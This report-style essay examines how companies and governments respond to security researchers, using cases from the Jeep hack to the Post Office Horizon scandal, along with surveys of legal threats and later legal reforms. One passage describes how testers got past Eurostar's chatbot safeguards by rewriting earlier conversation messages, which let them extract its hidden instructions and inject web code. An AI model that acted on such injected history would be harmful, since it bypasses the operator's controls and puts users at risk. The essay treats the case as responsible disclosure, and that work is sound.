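Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network in July 2015, while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, was driving it on a motorway. They got in through the car's entertainment system, which accepted connections from elsewhere on the network, then rewrote the software on a neighbouring chip to pass commands to the rest of the car. From Miller's house they turned on the wipers and cut the transmission. They could also disable the brakes at low speed.

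The researchers had been sharing their work with Fiat Chrysler for about nine months when the article appeared. Just before then, the company released a patch that owners could install from a USB stick or have a dealer install. Few owners would have understood from the company's announcement why they needed the patch. Three days after the article, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. By then, the mobile carrier had blocked the route the attack used.

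American law requires a carmaker that discovers a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), notify owners and repair it for free. If the company won't act, NHTSA can order a recall. In terms of the earlier patching model, this power makes the vendor bear more of its customers' losses. It also shifts the argument from the critic's conduct to the product's safety, because NHTSA has to decide whether the cars are dangerous regardless of who found the defect.

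Fiat Chrysler could recall and repair the cars without conceding much to the critics who had made the recall necessary. It said it had found no defect and was acting out of caution, and it criticised the publication of instructions that might help hackers.

The company also had unusual reasons to cooperate. NHTSA had held a public hearing at the start of that month about the company's failures in earlier recalls, and the company agreed to a $105 million penalty two days after the Jeep recall. A carmaker on better terms with its regulator might have resisted for longer. The effect of recall power is also hard to separate from that of a frightening article.

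In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, took over a General Motors car through its OnStar communication system. They told the company privately and didn't name the model when they published. *Wired* reported in 2015 that General Motors had needed almost five years to protect the affected cars fully. Some of that delay was technical, because the company had no established way to update the cars remotely. But General Motors would have found it much harder to take five years if drivers had known about the flaw.

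Miller and Valasek put other people at risk, and critics said so at the time. A test on a private track would have shown the same flaw more safely, but it might not have led to a recall in three days.

Recall powers also don't cover every security flaw. A weak immobiliser makes a car easier to steal but no more dangerous to drive, so it would have been hard to justify a recall for the Volkswagen flaw under a law about safety defects.

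### Pacemakers and a short-seller

MedSec, a small security company, found flaws in pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. Without telling St. Jude, it took the findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specialises in short-selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude, agreed to pay MedSec according to the profits, and published a report in August 2016 that left out the technical details needed for an attack. St. Jude's shares closed about 5 per cent lower that day. Abbott was in the middle of buying St. Jude for $25 billion, so a lasting fall could have been very expensive.

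St. Jude called the claims false and sued both firms in September for defamation and for trying to profit by frightening patients and doctors. The company had some independent support from a University of Michigan team, which examined one of the supposed crashes and found that a pacemaker produced the same error messages when it wasn't connected to a heart. In October the security firm Bishop Fox, which Muddy Waters' lawyers had hired, said it had reproduced several of the attacks.

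In January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Homeland Security settled most of the technical dispute by confirming flaws in the Merlin@home transmitter, a bedside device that collects data from the implant. An attacker could have used the transmitter to drain the implant's battery or deliver inappropriate shocks. St. Jude, which Abbott had bought a few days earlier, released a patch that the transmitters would download automatically. The FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed.

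That April the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter. Its inspectors had found that St. Jude paid for an outside security assessment in 2014 and failed to take proper account of the results. The assessors, who had no bet against St. Jude's shares, had therefore warned the company of some of its problems two years before Muddy Waters published.

The pacemakers themselves got new firmware in August 2017. About 465,000 American patients had an affected model, and the update required a clinic visit and took about three minutes. Based on earlier updates, the FDA put the chance of a pacemaker failing completely at 0.003 per cent and of it losing its settings at 0.023 per cent. At those rates, updating every patient's pacemaker would have caused about 14 to fail and 107 to lose their settings. The FDA therefore advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors, and recommended against removing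 the devices. Nobody had reported an attack, so declining the update was a sensible choice for some patients.

The case gives companies their best argument about market manipulation. Short-sellers can profit from an exaggerated claim if investors believe it for long enough, and they also profit from surprise. To use invented numbers, if Muddy Waters had bet $10 million, a 5 per cent fall would have earned it $500,000. If St. Jude had received a private warning and announced the flaw together with a patch, the shares might have fallen by only 1 per cent, earning Muddy Waters $100,000. Studies of share prices find larger falls when no patch is ready. A researcher with this kind of deal is therefore paid to leave patients exposed on the day of publication, whereas a bug bounty usually pays researchers to report a flaw privately so that it can be patched first.

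MedSec replied that St. Jude had neglected security for years and would have suppressed a private report. The 2014 assessment makes that fear look quite reasonable. But MedSec could have gone to the FDA or Homeland Security first, as the researchers who tested Voatz's voting app later went to CISA. That would have avoided relying on St. Jude's goodwill, though it would also have ruined the short sale of St. Jude's stock.

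The critics' financial stake gave St. Jude something to attack other than the findings, and its defamation suit made it awkward to admit later that parts of the report were right. The takeover probably made this worse. The critics' stake didn't stop regulators from investigating, because the FDA could test the claims without deciding whether it approved of the people making them. Without a regulator, investors and patients would have had to decide which of two parties to believe when each stood to gain or lose a great deal of money.

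### The reviewers the Post Office invited

St. Jude could set aside its 2014 assessment because it had commissioned the work and nobody outside was waiting for the result. Britain's state-owned Post Office was less free to ignore the outside reviewers it appointed in 2012, because members of Parliament were watching. That dispute concerned the reliability of its accounting system, Horizon, not hacking, but it is relevant because the reviewers worked by invitation and on the Post Office's terms, and the case is exceptionally well documented.

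In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a branch accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually required the sub-postmaster who ran the branch to pay it, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. Sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates said the system was at fault. A group of MPs under James Arbuthnot took up their complaints, and the Post Office agreed to hire Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants run by Ron Warmington and Ian Henderson.

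At first the arrangement worked. In an interim report in July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but disclosed two faults that had affected 76 branches. Within days, the review led Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, to warn that an expert witness from Fujitsu had known of faults and failed to mention them in court. The convicted sub-postmasters did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020.

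The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme, and Second Sight investigated the individual cases. Second Sight asked for the internal files behind the prosecutions, which might show what the Post Office had known when it accused people. In February 2015 Henderson told a parliamentary committee that the Post Office was refusing full access. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, told the committee that the company had provided the appropriate information. The Post Office argued that some files were legally privileged, and that the accountants were straying into questions of contract and criminal law that they had not been hired to address.

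That objection had some merit on legal questions, but Second Sight could hardly review whether prosecutions had rested on bad data without seeing the prosecution files. In March, shortly before Second Sight's final report was due, the Post Office closed the working group that oversaw the scheme and gave Second Sight notice. The report, finished in April, found that the Post Office had often failed to look for the cause of a shortfall before demanding money or prosecuting. It was confidential, but the BBC soon obtained a copy.

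The Post Office kept saying there was no evidence of a systemic fault, and it took a lawsuit by Bates and more than 500 others to refute this. In December 2019, after seeing Fujitsu's own records of known errors, the High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. For more than four years between Second Sight's dismissal and the High Court's ruling, the Post Office could quote the reviewers' cautious first report and ignore their critical last one.

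Second Sight struggled because the Post Office controlled the documents, the scope of the work, the publication of the results and the length of the contract. MPs' interest protected the reviewers for a while, but MPs could only ask questions. The evidence changed once a court could order disclosure. Henderson told the later public inquiry that by early 2015 he had come to believe he was dealing with a cover-up. Even if one discounts his view because he had lost his contract, a review is not a useful test when the system's owner refuses access and then cites the absence of evidence.

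### A competitor's researchers in Poland

SPS, an independent workshop, serviced some trains made by the Polish company Newag and could not get them to start again. It hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out why. They reported that the trains' software contained hidden locks. According to *Research Threats*, these could activate when a train was in a certain location, had parts replaced or stood still for a long time, and one was set for a date in November 2021. The researchers presented some of their findings at a hacker congress in Germany in December 2023.

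Newag denied ever putting such locks in its trains and said SPS was running a smear campaign to escape contractual penalties of up to $500,000 for late work. In June 2024 it sued the researchers for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and that September it filed a second suit, for defamation. Both suits were still pending in May 2025. The Polish civil-liberties group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog considers them strategic suits meant to silence critics.

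SPS had an obvious interest in blaming the manufacturer, but it started investigating because it had trains that wouldn't start. A company's competitors are often the only people willing to pay for this kind of work. The findings can be checked against the software, regardless of what SPS owed its customers.

Newag's copyright claim doesn't necessarily contradict its denial, since copying code may infringe copyright even if the code is harmless. Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, because rivals could use published code to skip years of development. A train operator might also worry about outsiders changing software that affects safety. But the case for secrecy is weakest when the secret is the alleged misconduct. If Newag could stop researchers from describing the code, customers would have no good way to find out whether the locks existed.

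### When a report looks like blackmail

Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, found flaws in the customer-service chatbot of the train operator Eurostar in 2025. Each time a customer wrote a message, the website sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server, but the server checked only the newest message against its safety rules. A tester could rewrite an earlier message to contain any instructions, as long as the newest one was harmless. The firm got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions this way. It could also make the chatbot display web code of the tester's choosing, though it had demonstrated this only in the tester's own browser.

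Pen Test Partners reported this in June through Eurostar's published disclosure address and got no reply. It sent a reminder, then contacted a Eurostar security executive through LinkedIn. Eurostar had meanwhile handed its disclosure programme to an outside company and seems to have lost the original report. When the firm kept pressing, the executive suggested that some people might consider this blackmail. Eurostar eventually found the report and fixed at least some of the flaws, and the firm published its account in December.

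The accusation was unfair, because Pen Test Partners had not asked for money. In Malta, FreeHour interpreted the students' email in a similar way. A company that gets few such reports may have seen messages that describe a flaw, set a deadline and make a request mainly from criminals.

Criminals also use the language of security research. In 2016 two hackers took the data of 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded payment. Uber gave them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign confidentiality agreements, which made the extortion payment look like a reward for research. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an official investigation and concealing the crime.

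An extortionist offers to stay silent in return for money, whereas a researcher with a deadline will publish whether or not the company pays. This difference is usually enough to tell them apart. By this test, the students in Malta weren't close to extortion, since they only asked whether they might qualify for a bounty, and Pen Test Partners was even further from it.

### Microsoft and a former insider

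Microsoft's dispute with Nightmare Eclipse (Abdelhamid Naceri) is harder to judge than any of these cases, partly because his past at the company became public only after most people had taken sides.

The releases began on 2 April 2026 with a flaw called BlueHammer in Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. In late May, Microsoft's statement *A shared responsibility* (2026) listed six flaws that the company said had been published before it received the details. The statement called the release of attack code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable". Many read one passage as a threat. It promised more cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity", but did not name the researcher.

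Microsoft had good evidence of danger to its customers. SOC Prime's *Nightmare-Eclipse Moves from Public PoC to Real-World Attacks* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security firm Huntress documented in April, within three weeks of the first release, in which attackers used three of the published tools. The attackers had already entered the network with stolen login details, and the tools helped them gain more control over its machines. Burnel (2026), in *Windows Zero-Days*, adds that three of the flaws are now on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited. He also notes that the researcher nearly always published within hours of Microsoft's monthly security updates. That timing leaves customers waiting about a month for the next regular updates, unless Microsoft issues a patch early.

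Security researchers mostly objected to the threat. Katie Moussouris, who had started Microsoft's bug bounty, told TechCrunch that mentioning the Digital Crimes Unit was "over the top" and would only make researchers distrust the company (The Next Web, *Microsoft threatens security researcher Nightmare Eclipse*). *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026), written by a former federal prosecutor, argued that companies should reserve the language of criminal law for cases of malice, harm and unlawful access.

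Microsoft's clarification of 1 June kept one exception. The company would still work with the police when someone broke the law and harmed its customers. According to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*, Microsoft also admitted that some of its dealings with researchers had "fallen short". It didn't answer Nightmare Eclipse's specific allegations that it had withheld bounties, removed a credit and deleted the account used for reporting flaws.

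The researcher claimed to have reported the flaws to Microsoft beforehand, but Microsoft said it had not received the details, and public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. If Microsoft did delete the researcher's account, it closed that reporting channel and then blamed the researcher for not using it. Microsoft says, however, that anyone may submit reports through its public portal, regardless of past dealings.

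Naceri had worked on the Microsoft team that handles outside reports. According to the account he published this September, as Burnel relates it, managers told him in September 2024 that he had put customers at risk by sharing information about a flaw with outsiders, but never gave him details. He turned down an offer of €55,000 and a year's salary, sued for unfair dismissal in Germany and lost almost entirely. He says the releases were a protest against his dismissal and had nothing to do with bounties. Microsoft had not publicly responded to this account by mid-September. WinFuture's *Ex-MS-Angestellter aus Deutschland* (2026) reports that he also withdrew an earlier claim that Microsoft had sued him.

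This makes Naceri a poor example of an outside critic whose only complaint was slow repair. Better handling of his reports might not have satisfied someone who wanted his job and his right to stay in Germany. Some of the roughly 14 flaws he has published since April were in products from other companies, including CrowdStrike and Nvidia, which is hard to explain as a protest against Microsoft. The researchers who defended him in May did not know most of this. Microsoft presumably knew he was a former employee, but it couldn't easily have explained the background without publicly discussing his dismissal.

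The flaws were real, and Microsoft fixed them while condemning their publication. Zero Day Initiative's *The June 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) identified a fix for one of the six listed flaws and what appeared to be a fix for another. In September Naceri released ShieldCrash, which he says bypasses one of Microsoft's later patches. If it does, Naceri, a hostile critic, was checking the repairs more thoroughly than Microsoft had.

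The warning didn't stop Naceri. Days later, he wrote that other researchers had begun sending him flaws they had found, and Arghire (2026), in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*, reported another release in November. Threats work best on people with a career or an employer to protect, and Naceri had already lost his job. Researchers with more to lose, who might otherwise have reported a flaw privately, were probably more likely to take the warning seriously.

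## Surveys and registers of threats against researchers

Case records can't show how often institutions threaten critics or how much research the threats prevent. For example, nobody can count the researchers who read Microsoft's warning in May 2026 and decided to keep a flaw to themselves. Two registers and a handful of surveys provide better evidence, though each has its own bias.

### The registers

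The larger register is disclose.io's *Research Threats*. In July 2026 it listed 75 confirmed incidents going back to 2000, four unconfirmed incidents, five in which the researcher had probably broken the law, and ten cancelled conference talks. According to an older copy, volunteers built the register partly from a list kept by the security website Attrition.org, with permission. Attrition stopped updating its list in May 2021. Many entries in *Research Threats* are copies from Attrition's list, so finding an incident in both doesn't independently confirm it.

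A cease-and-desist letter is enough for an entry, even if the company never follows it up. The compilers may also include documented financial threats, such as cancelling a contract. Some entries are doubtful. Missouri's dispute with a newspaper reporter over a leaky state website appears twice. Hari Prasad, the Indian voting-machine researcher, appears both as a confirmed victim and among those who "crossed the line". Another entry concerns a cancelled talk on smart electricity meters, which the speaker's employer may have withdrawn because the meter's vendor had become a client.

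Technology companies make up the largest group. Seven entries concern public transport, including the Boston, Mifare and Newag disputes, and three concern voting machines. Schools, universities and their software suppliers also appear repeatedly. At least eight entries involve companies that sell computer security products, which suggests that expertise in security doesn't guarantee a calm response to criticism. No entry in the register concerns a test of an AI model.

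These counts don't show which sectors are most hostile, because nobody knows how many reports each sector received. Transport authorities may threaten researchers unusually often, or researchers may test fare cards more often because they use them. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The register has eight entries for 2015 and none for 2018 or 2025, which probably reflects how much time the volunteers had more than how companies behaved.

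The register also omits well-documented cases, including St. Jude's lawsuit against MedSec and Voatz's reporting of a student to the authorities. It probably overrepresents severe responses. Police, prosecutors or a criminal court became involved in about a quarter of the confirmed entries, a far higher share than lawsuits and investigations have in any of the surveys.

### Worry among people who report flaws

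In 2015 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought together companies, researchers and civil-liberties groups to study the disclosure of security flaws. One of their working groups surveyed 414 researchers in 51 countries. According to NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016), 92 per cent usually reported flaws to the vendor or through an intermediary. Another 4 per cent usually went public without telling either, and 4 per cent usually told nobody. Yet 60 per cent said concern about legal threats made them hesitate before reporting.

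Most of these researchers were evidently worried but cooperated anyway. Poor communication seems to have done more than worry to push them towards publishing. More than a quarter had published a flaw after a deadline passed without a proper response, and another fifth had seriously considered it. Ninety-five per cent expected the vendor to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, but only 58 per cent had been told. Only 15 per cent expected to be paid.

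The working group asked researchers whether they worried about threats, but not whether they had received any. It also surveyed 285 companies without asking whether they had ever threatened anyone, although their legal departments could answer that question better than anyone else.

The group recruited respondents through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected most of them to have some experience of disclosure already. The 92 per cent figure is therefore probably higher than the rate among everyone who finds a flaw, since someone who found one by chance and kept quiet had little reason to fill in the form.

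### Asking permission first

Researchers worried about the law can ask a company for permission before testing its product. For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) recruited two university professors and two independent researchers to email 75 makers of consumer electronics and software, asking each for permission to test one product. About half of the emails mentioned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which made no statistically clear difference to the responses. Three of the four researchers followed up unanswered emails with a letter to the company's legal department.

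Only 36 companies replied, and 15 gave permission. The professors did much better than the independent researchers:

| | Professors | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies contacted | 38 | 37 |
| Replied to the email | 26 | 6 |
| Replied only after a letter | 4 | 0 |
| Gave permission | 13 | 2 |

The statistical comparison left out 16 companies that might never have received the request and six with which the researchers had broken off the exchange. Among the rest, the professors got permission from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 20, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had assigned the companies largely at random, but with only two professors and two independent researchers, the professors' personal reputations may explain some of the gap. More of the professors' companies also had a published disclosure policy.

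Thirteen of the 15 companies attached conditions to their permission, and most wanted advance warning of any findings. Two required a non-disclosure agreement, and four wanted editorial control over the published report. Some AI developers have a similar right to redact their evaluators' reports. A researcher who asks permission first may therefore be safer from a lawsuit but less free to publish.

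A company that ignores or refuses such a request isn't necessarily hostile. The researchers were asking it to give up legal rights before anyone knew what they would find, and one company refused for roughly that reason. Another company's lawyer asked what say it would have over the report. To keep the exchanges comparable, the researchers also avoided phone calls, which a real researcher could have made, and several companies lost interest as a result.

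The canvass still weakens a claim by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, that almost all software companies already had careful processes for working with independent researchers. Only 18 of the 53 companies in the final comparison had a public disclosure policy, although many of the 53 mainly made devices.

### Who has received a threat

The alliance had also argued that there was little evidence that the copyright act deterred researchers from good-faith testing. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues addressed this by emailing survey invitations to 1,369 people who had posted to mailing lists about vulnerabilities. They got 110 usable responses. The invitation mentioned "challenges" but not the law, and the survey listed legal concerns as one of five possible reasons for not studying a product. This should have made people less likely to respond just because they had a grievance.

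Of the 110 respondents, 49 per cent had feared legal action over their research and 22 per cent had received a legal threat, but only two had been defendants in court. About 38 per cent agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with this reason as they were, on average, with the others, such as a lack of time or data. The survey covered legal risk in general, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the copyright act.

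Only 8 per cent of the people invited gave usable answers. If nobody else on the list had received a threat, the rate for the whole list would be below 2 per cent. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the overall rate depends on the people who didn't answer.

*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) found a much higher rate. "Dissent Doe" is the pseudonym of the journalist behind DataBreaches.net, and Zack Whittaker writes a security newsletter. From December 2025 to January 2026, they used their own sites and social media to advertise an online survey about threats. Ninety researchers and 22 journalists responded.

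Of these 112 people, 77 per cent had experienced some kind of threat, including threats from criminals. In the published report, the figure for legal threats is 69 per cent, but this appears to be a share of the 86 people who reported any threat. Among all respondents, the figure is about 53 per cent, or 59 people, and it differs little between researchers and journalists.

Most of the legal threats stopped well short of court. Among those who had faced them, 79 per cent had received an informal threat, such as an email or a call, and 69 per cent a formal demand or letter. Seventeen per cent had received a subpoena or other demand for information. Eight per cent, or about five people, mentioned a federal investigation, and the same share mentioned a lawsuit.

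Nearly three-quarters of the people who received legal threats consulted a lawyer, and 63 per cent never retracted or changed their work in response. The rest had done so at least once, sometimes because an employer didn't want a legal fight or because they had no lawyer to assess the risk. Some of those changes may have been justified, since a company can be right that a report contains a mistake. Among researchers whom criminals had threatened, 85 per cent stood by their work, even though some had received death threats. Many people didn't find the criminals' threats credible, whereas a law firm's letter usually comes from someone who could sue.

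Doe and Whittaker expected people who had been threatened to be more likely to respond, so they were somewhat surprised that 23 per cent of respondents had never received a threat. Inexperience doesn't explain this, because most of that group had worked in the field for at least three years. Some credited anonymity or publishing under an organisation's name. Others credited their efforts to reach the owner and coordinate disclosure, which is sensible but didn't protect the students in Malta.

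### How common threats are

The three surveys look as if they disagree, but they measured different things:

| | NTIA, 2016 | Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | Doe and Whittaker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 414 researchers | 110 researchers | 90 researchers, 22 journalists |
| Recruitment | Publicity about disclosure | Emails to mailing-list members | Publicity about threats |
| Worried about legal action | 60% | 49% | No separate figure |
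| Had received a legal threat | Not asked | 22% | About 53% |
| Had faced a lawsuit | Not asked | 2 people | About 5 people |

The rise from 22 to 53 per cent is poor evidence that threats became more common. The 2026 survey openly sought people with experience of threats, and it counted threats against a respondent's employer. Recruitment alone could produce a gap this large. If a fifth of researchers had received a threat, and they were four times as likely as the others to respond, half of the respondents would report one.

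Both surveys measure how many people have ever received a threat, not how likely any one report is to provoke one. Suppose 100 researchers each report 50 flaws over a career, and 22 of them receive a single threat. Then 22% of the researchers have been threatened, but less than half a per cent of the reports led to a threat. This would reconcile the surveys with the friendly replies in the Heartbleed experiment, where the researchers sent each operator a routine warning.

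The surveys show that the registers miss most threats. Of the 59 people in the 2026 survey who had received legal threats, 58 per cent reported one or two, 27 per cent three or four, and 15 per cent five or more. Even at the bottom of each range, that makes about 127 threats, compared with the 75 incidents that disclose.io had confirmed worldwide over 26 years. Some colleagues may have counted the same threat, but the true number must still be many times larger than the register's count.

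### Research that doesn't happen

The chilling effect is harder to measure than threats, because a study that nobody started leaves no record. In 2026, 44 per cent of respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work, but this included fear of criminals. The 2017 figure of 38 per cent who had avoided a target is a better measure of legal fear. It still doesn't show how many flaws went unfound, since a researcher who drops one product may study another. Some respondents said they avoided companies known for threatening researchers. If that is common, threatening one researcher can also protect a company from future critics.

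Two of the people Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had recruited for their study withdrew because they feared retribution just for asking permission. They dealt regularly with manufacturers, which also funded some of their projects.

Interviews describe in more detail what researchers give up. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who had supported thousands of others. All 36 had experienced legal risk, so the interviews can't show how common it is. Still, disclose.io welcomed the study in *Above the Parapets* because the case against broad anti-hacking laws had relied on anecdotes for years.

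*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, describes people who abandoned projects, avoided whole subjects or found flaws and told nobody. A stranger offered one researcher a large sum for a collection of unreported flaws and a promise of silence. The researcher was tempted but says they didn't sell. Fear of legal action can leave customers exposed to unreported flaws and create a secret stock of them for criminals to steal or buy.

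The researchers named contracts far more often than anti-hacking laws as a source of risk. This matters most for online services, including AI models, where the owner controls access.

### Why fear exceeds experience

In 2017, more than twice as many researchers had feared legal action as had received a threat, and very few had ended up in court. Part of the gap probably comes from confusion about the law, since some respondents to the 2026 survey seemed unsure how to judge their legal risk. A register that lists many raids and arrests is also unlikely to reassure researchers.

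But fear can be reasonable even when the danger is rare. One of the researchers whom Park and Thomas interviewed spent many months in jail, and another lost weight from worry after receiving legal threats in graduate school. Fear also reduces the number of threats, because researchers who avoid a litigious company aren't threatened by it. A low rate of threats could therefore mean that companies are tolerant or that researchers have learned to avoid the litigious ones.

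Legal help narrows the gap, since some threats disappear as soon as a lawyer replies. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspected that universities protect their researchers better than independents can protect themselves, but interviewees who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt safer in industry. They also described university lawyers more negatively than positively. One participant warned that those lawyers "are there to protect the university", which may care more about ending the dispute than about getting the research published.

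## What changed when the law on security research changed

Since 2015, the United States and several European countries have removed some of the legal risks that make researchers hesitate. If bad law was a major cause of hostility, threats should have become rarer after these changes. This is hard to check because nobody appears to have counted threats the same way before and after a reform, and because the reforms overlapped with each other and with the spread of bug bounties. The available comparisons are more informative about how much research and reporting took place than about how institutions behaved.

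### Copyright exemptions in the United States

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2021) notes that the copyright act of 1998 already contained an exception for "security testing". The exception's conditions were so vague that few researchers relied on it. Anyone who wants a further exemption has to show that the case for it is more likely right than wrong (a "preponderance of the evidence").

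In October 2015 researchers won an exemption for consumer devices, voting machines, cars and medical implants. They had to acquire the device lawfully, test it in a controlled setting and obey every other law. The Environmental Protection Agency had opposed including cars, reasonably worrying that owners might use the exemption to disable emissions controls. But in September the agency had accused Volkswagen of hiding code in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, which was a good argument for letting outsiders inspect car software. The Librarian of Congress delayed the exemption by a year for everything except voting machines so that other regulators could prepare.

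In 2018 the Librarian dropped the exemption's limits on the type of device and its requirement for a controlled setting. Since 2021 the exemption has no longer depended on obeying other laws, so a researcher who breaches the anti-hacking statute doesn't automatically lose the exemption too. Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201* lists it among the exemptions in the 2024 rule. The Office refused a separate exemption for AI testing, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The existing exemption still covers only the act of breaking a digital lock, and the Librarian has no power to exempt people who distribute tools for doing so.

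Voting machines allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The Voting Village, where hackers openly take apart second-hand machines, began in 2017 and would have been legally risky before the exemption. But the Princeton group took apart a Diebold machine in 2006 without that protection, so the exemption probably made such research easier and more public without being essential to it.

The change in the law didn't make vendors friendlier to their critics. Diebold used copyright law against its critics in 2003, and ES&S used defamation law in 2021, more than five years after the security research exemption began covering voting machines. These were different companies answering different criticisms, but an institution that loses one legal tool can often use another.

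### Van Buren and the policy on prosecutions

*Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for work. In June 2021 the Supreme Court decided six to three that this didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains. The majority described the test as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*). Under it, an employee who may open a customer's file doesn't break the Act by reading it out of curiosity, but one who gets into a colleague's locked mailbox may well. Voatz had argued in its brief for the broader reading of the Act.

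In a footnote, the court left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a contract or written policy can too. EFF, which campaigns for a narrower statute, thinks the rest of the opinion makes it hard for a company to make access a crime just through clever wording in its terms of service. The ruling also does little for people who never had permission. An uninvited researcher who gets past the login page of someone else's server is still at legal risk, as before 2021.

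In May 2022 the Justice Department went further and told federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a charge. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if the specialists object.

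It is unclear how much effect the policy had. When Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced it, she said the department had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research". If that was true, the policy had few prosecutions to prevent. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* also expresses doubt that it changed much in practice.

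Even a real improvement would be difficult to detect. Suppose federal prosecutors had charged an average of one good-faith researcher every two years, an invented rate. Four years without a charge would happen by chance about 14 per cent of the time, even if the policy had no effect.

The policy also applies only late in a case. Investigators may not know whether someone acted in good faith until they investigate, and by then they may have seized the person's computers. The students in Malta and Joaquín Sorianello in Buenos Aires suffered most from the raids, and a similar rule about charging might not have prevented them.

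EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) points out that the policy does not affect civil suits or state anti-hacking laws, some of which are broader than the federal one. The policy did not stop Columbus, Ohio, from suing Connor Goodwolf two years after the announcement. Nor could a federal charging policy have stopped the burglary charges that an Iowa county had earlier brought against the two Coalfire testers. The department can also withdraw its policy without asking Congress.

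### What federal agencies had to publish

In September 2020 CISA ordered every civilian agency to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how outsiders may look for flaws and report them. CISA (2020) described this as a way to make reporting easier for the public. The directive also required agencies to respond to reports and to promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research that followed the policy. They couldn't demand indefinite silence from the people who reported flaws.

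CISA then opened a shared reporting platform in July 2021. A contractor checks each report first and passes on the valid ones. Its results appear in CISA's *VDP Platform Annual Report* (2023) and, for the following year, in an article by The Record:

| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 4,091 | 7,058 |
| Valid reports | 1,330 | 1,094 |
| Flaws fixed | 1,119 | 872 |

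Agencies fixed 84 per cent of the valid flaws in the first period and about 80 per cent in the second. Repairs in the first period took 38 days on average, though that presumably excludes flaws not yet fixed. The agencies did better than the recipients in the notification experiments, most of whom did nothing, but those recipients got unsolicited reports from strangers, while the agencies had a legal duty to handle reports and a contractor to sort them.

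The average number of reports rose from about 230 to 590 a month, but valid reports rose only from about 74 to 91, even though more agencies had joined. An open invitation therefore leaves agencies with many invalid reports to sort through. By contrast, when the Department of Homeland Security ran a bounty for 726 invited researchers, few reports needed filtering out. The researchers found 235 flaws and earned $329,900, or about $1,400 per flaw.

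CISA also compared agencies before and after they joined the platform. The average agency received three reports in the quarter before joining and 70 in the quarter after, while valid reports rose from one to 16. This is the clearest before-and-after result in the American record, but it shows the effect of joining the platform rather than the effect of the directive. The deadline for publishing a policy had passed before the platform opened, so most agencies should already have been promising not to take legal action. The Department of Labor said its policy had "hardly received any (researcher) attention" before the platform.

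The promise alone evidently attracted few reports. Researchers also needed a place where they could find the policy and expect a reply. Some of the jump probably reflects the target's novelty, since CISA compared only one quarter before with one quarter after. The figures also don't cover threats against researchers, so they can't show whether agencies had treated researchers badly before.

### Duties on manufacturers

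A safe harbor restrains the institution but doesn't make anyone repair a flaw. Other laws do that more directly. Since March 2023, American law has required companies seeking approval for a new connected medical device to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale. The plan must include a procedure for coordinated disclosure. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks such a plan, which gives it power over the company when the company most needs its approval. The requirement doesn't cover devices already on the market unless the maker seeks approval for a change, and many implants stay in use for years.

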